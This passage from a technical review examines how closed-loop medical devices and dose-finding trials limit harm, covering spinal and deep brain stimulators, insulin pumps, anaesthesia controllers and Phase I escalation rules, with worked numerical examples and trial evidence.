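Saluda Medical's Evoke stimulator measures this activation directly. Each pulse makes many nerve fibres fire together, and the electrodes record the resulting voltage, the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), which is larger when more fibres fire. The device lowers the current when the ECAP is above a set target and raises it when the ECAP is below. According to *Sustained Long-Term Outcomes With Closed-Loop Spinal Cord Stimulation*, the aim is to keep activation near that target and within each patient's therapeutic window.

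The patient's sensations define that window. The clinician raises the current until the patient first feels tingling (the perception threshold), and then until the sensation becomes uncomfortable (the discomfort threshold). The target ECAP lies between the values recorded at these two points.

An invented example shows how this differs from a ceiling on current. While a patient is standing, the ECAP appears at 4 mA and grows by 10 µV for each further milliamp. The patient feels tingling at 4.5 mA (5 µV) and discomfort at 7 mA (30 µV), so the clinician picks a target of 15 µV, which takes 5.5 mA. When the patient lies down, the spinal cord moves closer to the electrodes. The ECAP then appears at 3 mA and grows by 15 µV per milliamp, so 5.5 mA would produce 37.5 µV, above the 30 µV that caused discomfort. A ceiling of 7 mA would not prevent this. The closed loop lowers the current to 4 mA,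 which restores the 15 µV.

The limit here applies to the body's response, so the amount of stimulation it allows changes as that response changes. The limit is still based on the discomfort the patient reported in the clinic, and such ratings can be unreliable.

*Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation* (2020) reported the main randomized trial, also called Evoke, which compared closed-loop with fixed-output stimulation in 134 patients. All of them received the same device and did not know which mode it was using. After 12 months, 83% of the closed-loop group and 61% of the fixed-output group had at least 50% less pain. The gap persisted at three years, with 78% and 49%, according to *ECAP-controlled closed-loop versus open-loop SCS for the treatment of chronic pain* (Mekhail, Levy and colleagues, 2024).

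This is much stronger evidence for a closed loop than ADAPT-PD provides, because both groups started with new implants and the patients were blinded. But the trial's main outcome was pain relief, and the two groups had similar safety profiles. The trial therefore does not establish that the loop makes stimulation safer, although the way the loop works makes that plausible.

### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

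Epilepsy stimulators such as the NeuroPace RNS, which Lampert and colleagues list, stimulate when they detect certain brain activity instead of regulating a current continuously. The RNS records brain activity on four channels, and a clinician programs it to recognize the patterns that accompany the start of the patient's seizures. When it detects one, it delivers a short burst of stimulation. The clinician sets the current, frequency and length of the burst in advance, so the device determines only when to stimulate.

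A false alarm gives the patient an unnecessary burst of stimulation at a setting the clinician has already chosen, while a missed detection can leave a seizure untreated. Because only the dose per burst is fixed, limiting the daily total requires a separate cap on the number of bursts.

### When the signal misleads the device

Like body movement, the heart's electrical activity can contaminate a brain recording in the beta range. The Percept stimulator averages the signal and waits before it responds, which removes many brief disturbances. In dual-threshold mode, the current also ramps slowly, so at the average rate above, a ten-second disturbance raises it by only about 0.06 mA. In single-threshold mode, the same disturbance can raise the current to the ceiling. These protections fail in both modes when a disturbance lasts for minutes, as dyskinesia can. Koeglsperger and colleagues judge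 that the safeguards in existing devices do not protect well enough against movement and outside interference.

If a patient has two implanted stimulators, pulses from one may interfere with the other's sensing and cause it to adjust the current. ADAPT-PD excluded such patients, and under the approved labelling, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in them.

Even a clean signal can mean different things at different times. Beta activity is weaker during sleep, so the current tends to fall at night. This may suit a sleeping patient, but a device with a fixed threshold cannot distinguish sleep from good symptom control, and too little current may explain some of the night-time cramping that Busch and colleagues saw. Beta activity also shifts over longer periods with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians have to recheck the thresholds. Surgery temporarily suppresses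 the signal, and Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least a month before turning on the adaptive mode.

The most serious weakness is that beta activity does not measure the side effects that the ceiling is there to prevent, such as slurred speech. If speech deteriorates while beta activity is high, the control rule will keep raising the current until it reaches the ceiling. Even for movement symptoms, beta activity explains only about 17 to 20% of the differences in severity between patients. It reflects slowness and, to a lesser extent, stiffness, but not tremor.

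Adaptive DBS offers no more protection against such side effects than the clinician's upper limit does. It may expose patients to more current than before, since the average upper limit in the Busch series was higher than the patients' earlier steady current. Spinal stimulation is better placed to prevent side effects because the ECAP measures the nerve activation that causes the discomfort.

Losing the signal altogether has opposite effects in the two loops. In adaptive DBS, a signal near zero looks like well-controlled symptoms, so the algorithm lowers the current to its lower limit, where symptoms should still be tolerable. In a spinal stimulator, a missing ECAP looks like too little stimulation, so the algorithm raises the current until it reaches a hard limit, unless the software recognizes the fault.

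The devices also differ in what treatment remains when the adaptive mode is paused or fails. Pausing it in adaptive DBS restores a fixed current, as happened for 25 people during set-up in ADAPT-PD. Pausing depends on someone noticing the problem and operating the controller, and FDA's summary rules out DBS for patients who cannot operate it and have no one to help. A spinal stimulator can return to fixed output, as in the trial's control group, but the patient's posture then affects the stimulation again. An epilepsy stimulator has no continuous treatment to return to, so if detection fails, the patient has only medication.

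## Limits in automatic insulin and anaesthetic delivery

Unlike a brain stimulator, which can correct a mistake by lowering the current, an insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and each dose keeps lowering blood glucose for hours. The pump therefore has to act on a forecast, before glucose is low, and its main safeguard is a limit on predicted harm.

Too much insulin can cause low blood glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which begins below 70 mg/dL. Severe cases can cause seizures and coma. Too little insulin is also dangerous, so an insulin pump cannot be made safe by switching it off. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

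### How a pump forecasts low glucose

A sensor under the skin sends the pump a new glucose reading every few minutes. Control-IQ, the dosing program in Tandem's pumps, uses these readings to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Introducing Control-IQ Technology* (2021), the program stops background insulin if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL and reduces it if the forecast is between 70 and 112.5. It increases background insulin if the forecast is above 160, and also gives a correction dose if the forecast is above 180.

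Suppose glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line forecast gives 60 mg/dL in half an hour, so the pump stops delivering insulin now, although the current reading is ideal. With only a fixed ceiling on the dose, the pump would have continued.

The Omnipod 5 forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead and the twiist pump six hours ahead, according to a comparison of five systems by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026). A longer forecast gives earlier warning, but it leaves more time for an unannounced meal or run to make the forecast wrong.

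The pump also has to account for insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still working. It estimates this amount from the size and timing of those doses and an assumed duration of action. If the pump gave 2 units 90 minutes ago and the effect fades in a straight line, half a unit is still active assuming a two-hour duration, compared with 1.25 units assuming four hours. Two hours is the most aggressive setting on the MiniMed 780G, because the pump then counts less of the earlier insulin as active and gives more.

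These systems use delivery limits alongside the forecast. The Omnipod 5 gives no automatic correction doses and delivers extra insulin automatically only by raising the background rate, up to its fourfold limit. Control-IQ gives at most one automatic correction an hour. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control-IQ supplement* puts each correction at 60% of the calculated dose.

### What happens when the sensor reads too high

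Suppose a pump aims for 120 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50, and half a unit is still active. The correction dose is

(reading − 120) / 50 − 0.5.

The patient's true glucose is 160 mg/dL, so the right dose is 0.3 units. But the sensor reads 220, so the formula gives 1.5 units, which is 1.2 units too many. Together with the half unit already active, this dose lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL, to 60, causing hypoglycaemia.

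If the sensor still reads 60 too high, it will now show 120, which is the target. The table shows what common safeguards would do, assuming a normal background rate of 0.8 units an hour.

| Safeguard | Depends on the glucose reading? | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting active insulin | No | Prevents a 2-unit dose but leaves the 1.2-unit error |
| Giving only 60% of the correction | The fraction does not | Gives 0.9 units, so glucose ends at 90 |
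| Capping delivery at four times the background rate | No | Spreads the 1.5 units over about 38 minutes |
| Suspending insulin before a low | Yes | Does not act, because the reading stays at or above 120 |
| Low-glucose alarm | Yes | Stays silent |
| Fallback after sensor loss | Only on whether readings arrive | Does not start, because readings still arrive |
| Finger-prick test before the dose | No | Shows 160, so the dose is 0.3 units |

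The 60% rule is the only automatic safeguard here that keeps glucose from falling too low, and it works without detecting the sensor error. When the sensor is right, the rule slows correction, so a patient whose glucose really is 220 ends at 150 instead of 120. The delivery cap helps if the sensor recovers within those 38 minutes, but not if the error lasts.

Suspension fails because it uses the same faulty reading as the dose. With a constant error of 60, the sensor would not show 70 until true glucose was 10. With a proportional error, it would show 70 when true glucose was 51, which is still too late. Even a timely suspension works slowly, because at 0.8 units an hour the pump would need to withhold background insulin for 90 minutes to offset the extra 1.2 units.

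A working glucose sensor can give falsely high readings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 algorithm warns that hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle-cell disease and some cancers, can cause this and lead to severe hypoglycaemia. Patients taking it should not use the algorithm. For other false readings, the best protection is a check that doesn't use the sensor. Tandem Diabetes Care tells users to test with a blood glucose meter when readings do not match their symptoms, but this only works if they notice the symptoms.

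The recent sensor recall with the most reported harm involved the opposite error. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to discard certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors because they could read too low for long periods. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* classes the recall as the most serious type. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

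The FDA describes how users could harm themselves by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. A pump connected to a sensor that reads too low could cause similar harm by automatically suspending insulin for someone whose glucose was already high. The injury figures don't distinguish pump users from people who dosed themselves, so they don't show how often pumps caused this harm.

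### When readings stop or arrive late

A missing reading is easier to detect than a wrong one, but the pump still needs a safe default dose when a reading is missing. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the US rule for these algorithms, requires manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established. The algorithm must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. That protects against impossible values, but not against a false glucose reading within the bounds, such as 220 mg/dL.

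According to ADCES, the systems respond differently when sensor readings stop. After 20 minutes without readings, Control-IQ returns to the background rates programmed for the user. The MiniMed 780G first uses a background rate calculated by its algorithm, then leaves automatic mode if the user does not enter a finger-prick result in time. The iLet, which has no manual mode, prompts the user for finger-prick results and can run on those for up to 72 hours. It then stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects, so its users need another way to take insulin.

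Three recent recalls involved software in this part of the system or close to it:

- In February 2025, Tandem recalled a version of its pump software that miscalculated glucose trends across a gap in readings, if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 63 units, but the recall is in the most serious class because of the harm that could result.
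- In August 2025, Tandem began a larger recall of 122,958 units. According to RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records, pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor could give an unexpected automatic correction dose.
- In March 2026, Beta Bionics recalled iLet software on 1,080 units because delayed readings could switch the pump to dosing without the sensor. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) explains that the pump would then keep giving background and meal insulin without reducing or suspending it for low glucose, unless the user entered a finger-prick result.

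The FDA notices for the first and third of these warn of severe high and low glucose but don't report how many people were injured. In the iLet fault, the fallback itself removed the protection against low glucose.

### Do these limits prevent severe lows?

In clinical studies, a severe episode of low blood sugar usually means one in which the patient needed help from another person. Such episodes are rare, so they are hard to study in a trial of ordinary size.

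The randomized trial *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* included a group whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled. In that group, people given an automated pump spent 4.8 percentage points less of their time below 70 mg/dL than people on injections. Across the whole trial, the rate of severe lows on the pump was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, but this represents about one event among 129 people over six months.

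Pooled trial results are also inconclusive. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* combined four trials with 508 participants and found a risk ratio of 1.70 for severe lows with automated delivery (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 4.60). Automation could therefore have reduced the risk by 37% or raised it to more than four times the level without automation.

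FDA also concluded that the main study of the Omnipod 5, which had no control group, was too small to assess differences in severe events. In the study, 240 people used the system for 13 weeks and had three episodes of severe low blood sugar, or about 5 per 100 patient-years. The investigators attributed none of them to the device. Median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.00% to 1.09% in adolescents and adults but barely changed in younger children. FDA cleared the algorithm and planned to order a further safety study after it went on sale.

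The best evidence on severe low blood sugar comes from everyday care. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,088 young people whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically with 6,834 who had a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. The rates below are per 100 patient-years.

| Event | Automatic adjustment | No automatic adjustment | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
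|---|---|---|---|
| Severe low | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69–1.03) |
| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48–0.97) |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37–2.40) |

The reduction in coma is encouraging, since coma is the most important harm for suspension to prevent. But these patients were not randomly assigned to their treatment, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

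*A nationwide 12-month observatory of automated insulin delivery* reports a much larger benefit, with the share of people who had a severe low falling from 4.1% to 0.9% after a year. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and if some people switched to automation because they had recently had a severe low, their risk would probably have fallen anyway.

The increase in ketoacidosis is a serious reason not to judge these systems by low glucose alone. The pooled trials in young people also found an increase, with seven cases on automation and one in the control groups. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomized trials, reports that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tubing and needle through which insulin enters the body) or to patients not using the device as intended. Automation could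 still contribute to such cases, because an algorithm can keep ordering insulin that blocked tubing doesn't deliver, and a user who trusts the automation may notice later. In the study by Karges and colleagues, the excess was greatest among young people with poor glucose control, at 5.25 cases per 100 patient-years against 1.53.

A forecast also can't protect a patient while the algorithm is off. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults who needed dialysis. One episode of severe hypoglycaemia occurred during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

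### Searching for a safe meal dose

Most automatic insulin pumps still need the user to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal. The pump calculates a dose from that amount and the user's personal settings, which may be wrong. *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) proposes finding the dose by Bayesian optimization instead, which means trying a dose at each meal and using the result to choose the next one.

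After each meal, the algorithm calculates two numbers from the sensor readings. The first is a penalty for high or low glucose over the next six hours, and the search tries to minimize it. The second is the safety margin, calculated by subtracting 70 from the lowest reading after the meal's glucose peak. A separate Gaussian process predicts each number for doses the patient has not tried.

For a dose x, let μ(x) be the predicted safety margin and σ(x) its standard deviation. The algorithm calculates a pessimistic margin,

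L(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x),

where a larger β makes it more cautious. It then picks the dose that minimizes

α(x) − τ ln L(x).

Here α(x) is an ordinary search score, such as the κ formula in the tremor example, and τ is a small positive number. As L approaches zero, −ln L grows without limit, which creates a barrier at the edge of the region considered safe. The logarithm is undefined beyond that edge, and the algorithm is not allowed to try doses there. These are called interior-point methods because the search stays inside the boundary.

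Suppose √β = 2. For 5 units of insulin, the model predicts a lowest glucose of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, so the pessimistic margin above the limit of 70 is 100 − 70 − 2 × 8 = 14. For 6 units, it predicts 92 with a standard deviation of 9, which leaves a margin of 4. For 7 units, it predicts 85 with a standard deviation of 10, so the margin is −5 and the algorithm rules out the dose, even though the predicted glucose is safe.

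With τ = 0.1, the value used in the insulin tests, the barrier worsens the score of the 6-unit dose by only 0.13 compared with the 5-unit dose. The barrier matters only very close to the edge. Nearly all the protection comes from using the pessimistic margin instead of the predicted one.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's comparisons with other methods support this. Another barrier method, which applied the logarithm to the predicted margin, caused severe low blood sugar at the second meal. An older method, which only made the algorithm less likely to choose doses that were probably unsafe, tried doses that they judged would be fatal in a real patient. A method that explicitly maps the set of safe doses performed about as well as theirs.

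The main test used ten virtual adults in a simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for some preclinical testing. Each ate 15 identical meals with 80 g of carbohydrate each. The search started at 0.5 units, could go up to 20, and found the best dose within five meals for every patient. Some noisy sensor readings fell below 70 mg/dL, but true glucose never did.

*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a follow-up by Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, made the task more realistic by varying meal size. The algorithm accounted for meal size and for glucose at the start of the meal. The ten virtual patients ate three meals a day for three weeks, 630 meals in total, and had five mild glucose lows, three in one patient and two in another. None went below 54 mg/dL, the paper's threshold for a severe low.

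These are good results for an algorithm that starts with no information about the patient. However, the mathematical guarantee that each dose is safe with a chosen high probability depends on the model's uncertainty being correct. This requires assumptions about how sharply glucose can respond to dose and how noisy the readings are, and nobody can fully check those assumptions in a new patient.

The search also needs a safe dose to start from. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle suggest zero, reasoning that it amounts to no intervention. Zero insulin satisfies this constraint, which covers only low glucose, but repeatedly eating without meal insulin is not safe for a person with type 1 diabetes. A second constraint on high glucose would address this, but the zero dose might then violate it.

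A persistently wrong sensor would be worse. If every reading were 60 too high, the algorithm would overestimate every safety margin by 60 and learn a boundary far inside the dangerous range. Data from more meals would reduce its estimated uncertainty about that boundary without correcting the error. The simulations included random sensor noise, which averages out over repeated meals, unlike a constant error. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle suggest adding the symptoms patients feel to the constraint, which would provide some information independent of the sensor.

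### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Closed-loop anaesthesia systems usually measure the bispectral index, a number that a monitor computes from electrical brain activity recorded on the forehead. It runs from 0, when the monitor detects no activity, to nearly 100 in a person who is awake. For surgery, anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60. The controller gives more of an anaesthetic such as propofol when the index rises above the target, and less when it falls too low.

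Controllers are good at keeping a measurement within a set range. *Closed-loop coadministration of propofol and remifentanil guided by bispectral index* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2011), a randomized trial, compared automatic with manual dosing of propofol and an opioid painkiller. The bispectral index stayed between 40 and 60 for 82% of the time with the controller and 71% with manual dosing. But the controller regulates this same index, so the result is little evidence of whether patients do better.

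Holding the index of anaesthetic depth at a particular level may not greatly affect survival. Short, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Anaesthetic depth and complications after major surgery*, randomly assigned 6,644 older patients to a target of 35 (deeper anaesthesia) or 50 (lighter). After a year, 7.2% of the deeper group and 6.5% of the lighter group had died, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial did not test closed loops, but its result makes a large survival benefit from tighter control of the index unlikely.

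The index can also give a misleading reading of consciousness. Schuller, Newell and colleagues (2015), in *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, gave ten people muscle relaxants without any anaesthetic. The index fell as low as 44 while the volunteers were fully awake but unable to move. A controller would treat 44 as adequate anaesthesia, much as the pump in the insulin example treats a false 120 as perfect control. Ketamine can cause the opposite error by raising the index while deepening anaesthesia, which would prompt the controller to give more propofol.

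Even an accurate index does not measure blood pressure, so a controller that uses only the index will keep increasing propofol if the index is high, whatever the pressure. Propofol widens blood vessels and can weaken the heartbeat, so the dose that brings the index to 50 may cause dangerously low pressure in someone who is frail or bleeding. Observational studies link a mean arterial pressure below about 65 mmHg during surgery to heart and kidney injury, although sicker patients are also more likely to have low pressure.

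A designer could block increases in propofol while blood pressure is low. But a patient who needs more anaesthetic might then wake during surgery, so the system would need to alert the anaesthetist. The designer could also add a separate loop to control blood pressure. In *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension* (2021), Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues tested a system that automatically adjusted a drug that raises blood pressure and advised clinicians when to give fluid. Patients spent 1.2% of surgery with low blood pressure, compared with 21.5% under manual control. With 38 patients, the trial was too small to establish whether the system prevents organ damage.

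## Limits set as an acceptable rate of side effects

Unlike designers of insulin pumps, who try to prevent every episode of severe low blood sugar, designers of early cancer drug trials decide in advance what share of patients may have a serious side effect. A formal rule then sets the next patients' dose.

The practice comes from chemotherapy. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) gives three reasons: the drugs' effect rose steeply with the dose, they also acted on tissue other than the tumour, and patients with a deadly disease and few alternatives were willing to accept substantial toxicity.

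A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose. The trial's protocol specifies which side effects count, usually severe or life-threatening ones, and how long investigators watch for them, often three or four weeks. The trial's designers also choose a target rate, the share of patients they accept having a DLT, commonly 20 to 33%. Investigators then look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target.

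### The 3+3 rule

The oldest common rule needs no statistical model. Three patients take a low dose, and the next step depends on how many of them have a DLT:

- If none does, the next three patients take the next higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The dose rises only if none of the new three has a DLT.
- If two or more do, escalation stops, and the MTD is a lower dose.

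The rule contains no target rate, but its behaviour follows from the arithmetic. If a dose causes DLTs in a share p of patients, the chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

| True DLT rate at the current dose | Chance that the dose rises |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule can therefore raise the dose too far or stop too early. When a dose harms half of patients, the rule still raises it about one time in six. Early stops happen because each dose tested adds a small chance of stopping. If five doses in a row each had a DLT rate of 10%, about four trials in ten would stop at or before the fifth.

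### Continual reassessment

Unlike the 3+3 rule, which uses only the results at the current dose, the continual reassessment method (CRM) uses the results at every dose to estimate a curve of toxicity against dose. The next patients get the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

Suppose the designers guess DLT rates of 5, 10, 20 and 35% for four doses. In case the guess is wrong, they consider two other curves equally likely. The more toxic one takes the square root of each rate, giving 22, 32, 45 and 59%. The milder one squares each rate, giving 0.25, 1, 4 and 12%. Three patients then take the third dose. (A real trial would start lower and allow a continuous range of curves.)

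Each curve gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the result. If one of the three patients has a DLT, the probabilities of the toxic, original and mild curves change from a third each to 45%, 42% and 12%. The new estimates are the average of the curves, weighted by these probabilities.

| Dose | First guess | Estimate after no DLT in three | Estimate after one DLT in three |
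|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 29% |
| 4 | 35% | 25% | 43% |

With a target of 20%, the next patients take dose 4 if there was no DLT and dose 2 if there was one. Nobody in this example has taken either dose, so both estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Escalation with overdose control

The 25% estimate for dose 4 averages curves that put its DLT rate at 12, 35 and 59%, so the true rate could be far above 25%. According to *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024), Babb and colleagues modified the CRM in 1998 by adding a rule that limits the probability of overdosing. The Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), a 2008 design whose curve has two adjustable parameters instead of one, uses a similar rule.

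A simplified version considers only the current dose and blocks escalation if the chance that its DLT rate exceeds 33% is above 25%. Suppose that, before the trial, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior). If none of six patients given the dose has a DLT, the chance that the rate exceeds 33% is 0.67⁷, or about 6%, so the rule allows escalation. If two of the six have a DLT, the chance is about 58%, so the rule blocks it. If one does, the chance is 27%, just over the limit, so the rule blocks an increase that the 3+3 rule would allow.

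Real designs also model how toxicity changes with dose, and they apply the limit to the next patients' dose. In the CRM example, after three patients without a DLT, the toxic and original curves have a combined probability of 43%. Dose 4 has a toxicity rate above 33% on both curves, so overdose control rules it out, although the plain CRM would choose it. Dose 3 is still allowed because its rate is above 33% only on the toxic curve, whose probability has fallen to 11%.

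Overdose control resembles the pessimistic margin in Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's insulin search, since both become stricter when the estimate is uncertain. But a margin of two standard deviations allows only about a 2% chance of crossing the limit, while overdose control here allows 25%.

Overdose control also needs some prior evidence. Under the uniform prior, a dose that nobody has taken has a 67% chance of exceeding the limit, so the rule would prohibit every dose, including the first. Designers have to supply a more informative prior or justify the starting dose another way. In 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on choosing the first human dose with computer models of how a drug acts in the body, as part of a move away from relying on animal toxicity studies.

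### How often the designs find the right dose

A real trial never reveals the true DLT rates, so statisticians compare designs in simulated trials where they set the rates. The 3+3 rule generally does badly. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* found that the rule gave many patients too low a dose and was not the most accurate design on any of the three toxicity curves. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compared seven designs in 15 scenarios and found that the 3+3 rule generally picked the right dose less often than the others.

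In the same comparison, the BLRM often failed to select the right dose, especially when that was the lowest one. The paper suggests that the model's 25% overdose control rule stopped escalation too early.

A popular compromise is the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which replaces the curve with two cut-offs fixed before the trial. For a target of 30%, the usual cut-offs are 23.6% and 35.8%. The dose rises if the observed DLT rate at the current dose is at or below the lower cut-off, falls if it is at or above the upper one, and otherwise stays the same. With one DLT in six patients (17%), the dose rises, and with two (33%), it stays the same. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* reports that BOIN finds the MTD more accurately than the 3+3 rule and is less likely to overdose patients than some other designs.

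Even the newer designs often choose the wrong dose. *BE-BOIN* compared four of them in simulated trials, most with about 70 to 80 patients, and on average they chose the correct MTD in only 52 to 56% of trials. The design based on the CRM gave an average of 3.9 more patients a dose above the MTD than BE-BOIN did. In one difficult scenario, it gave 19.4 patients such a dose, compared with 13.8 for BE-BOIN. But because it escalated more readily, it did better when the highest dose was the MTD, choosing correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 68% for BE-BOIN.

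Some of these errors matter little. The designs in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* were fairly accurate when neighbouring doses had clearly different DLT rates. They were much less accurate when the rates were close, but picking a neighbour of the correct dose is a smaller mistake in that case.

Papers also use "overdosed" in different ways. In *BE-BOIN*, it means that a patient received a dose above the MTD, whether or not the patient was harmed. *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* instead counts the trials in which a large share of patients, such as more than 60%, received doses above the MTD. With a 60% cutoff, a trial that gave half its patients such doses would not be counted.

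*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) calls early-phase trials the most successful application of Bayesian methods so far. Yet *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* says the 3+3 rule is still the most popular choice, partly because clinicians see the models as black boxes. Paperwork may also contribute. According to *Introduction of accelerated BOIN design and facilitation of its application* (2023), Japan's regulator has a checklist of points that a company must verify before using any other design for a cancer drug.

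### Side effects that appear late

All these rules depend on how long investigators watch for a DLT. A longer window catches more late side effects but delays every decision. Time-to-event designs reduce the delay by using results from patients who are still being watched. In a simple version, a patient who is halfway through the window without a DLT counts as half a patient without a DLT. *BE-BOIN* includes a method of this kind. In its first scenario, the simulated trial was about a quarter shorter than with a related design that lacked the method.

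These methods cannot account for harm that starts after the observation window closes. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect each month in 10% of the patients who have not yet had it. A trial with a one-month window would measure a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of 10% and probably raise the dose. After six months, 47% of patients (1 − 0.9⁶) would have had the side effect.

This is a serious problem for newer cancer drugs, which patients may take for months or years. According to FDA, many of these drugs block a specific molecular pathway in the tumour, and a dose below the MTD may work as well with fewer side effects. Companies have still often used the MTD, or the highest dose they tested, in the trials that support approval. Even mild diarrhoea, which would not count as a DLT, can make patients stop taking a drug if it lasts for months.

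In an article on the website of the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, the pharmacologist Mark Ratain blames regulators as well as companies. He says the FDA "basically gave oncology a pass" on finding the right dose because it wanted new drugs quickly, and that people mistakenly believed more drug was better.

The error was using short-term tolerance as the goal, and better statistics would not have fixed it. Even a design that found the maximum tolerated dose every time would choose too high a dose if a lower one worked as well.

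### What drug regulators ask for

FDA finalised its dosage guidance in August 2024 and still listed it as final in July 2026. The guidance recommends that companies compare several doses before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. The comparison needs enough patients to assess safety and the effect on tumours at each dose, but does not have to prove that one dose is superior. Companies should also set stopping rules for excessive toxicity in advance, and track how often patients interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or stop. The guidance is not binding, but FDA can put a trial on hold if the company has not adequately justified its doses.

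The position on Bayesian designs is less settled. FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) lists the CRM, BLRM and BOIN among the designs for finding an MTD, but adds that other approaches may suit modern targeted drugs better. Most of the draft, however, concerns Bayesian statistics in trials that test whether a drug works. FDA has separately designated BOIN as fit for purpose in early cancer trials.

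Regulators are also preparing an international guideline, E20, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It covers adaptive trials, in which investigators may change the trial itself by a rule fixed in advance, for example by dropping a dose after an interim analysis. ICH endorsed a draft for consultation in June 2025, and FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) followed in September. E20 was still a draft in mid-2026, when Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* listed only a guideline on good clinical practice as newly final. ICH scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026, so the status of E20 may have changed since. E20 would not settle how to escalate doses in early trials, because EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* describes its subject as confirmatory trials, the later ones that test whether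 a drug works.

FDA has also begun to consider AI for these decisions. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), published in April, FDA asked for advice on a proposed pilot that could include dose escalation. It asked how to measure AI's effect on side effects, but proposed no limit on the doses an AI system could recommend. Companies and academics responded by asking for clearer objectives and a governance structure with specific metrics, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

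### From a group of patients to one

A dose-escalation trial spreads the risk over many patients. Each usually contributes one result, and a patient who has a DLT typically stops treatment or takes a lower dose. In a search for one patient's best stimulator settings, the same person undergoes every test. If each of 20 tests had an independent 25% chance of causing harm, the patient would have five harmful tests on average and a 0.3% chance of avoiding harm. Keeping the chance of any harm across all 20 tests at 25% would require a limit of 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4%, for each test.

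Results from repeated tests on one person are not independent, however, and a group's DLT rate does not show how they are related. A rate of 25% could mean that every patient has a 25% chance of harm in each test, or that a quarter of patients react every time and the rest never do. A trial in which each patient contributes one result cannot distinguish these cases, but an algorithm that searches for settings within one patient must. In the second case, a single test shows whether a setting is safe for that patient, and repeating a harmful setting will cause harm again. Stimulation side effects are probably closer to the second case, at least over a short period, because they depend heavily on where the electrode lies.

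Earlier doses can also change the risk of later ones. For example, cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous immune reaction, may be milder or absent after the first dose, so FDA's dosage guidance suggests considering gradually increasing the dose within the same patient. The designs above estimate one DLT rate for each dose, so they would need an extra term to represent the effect of earlier doses.

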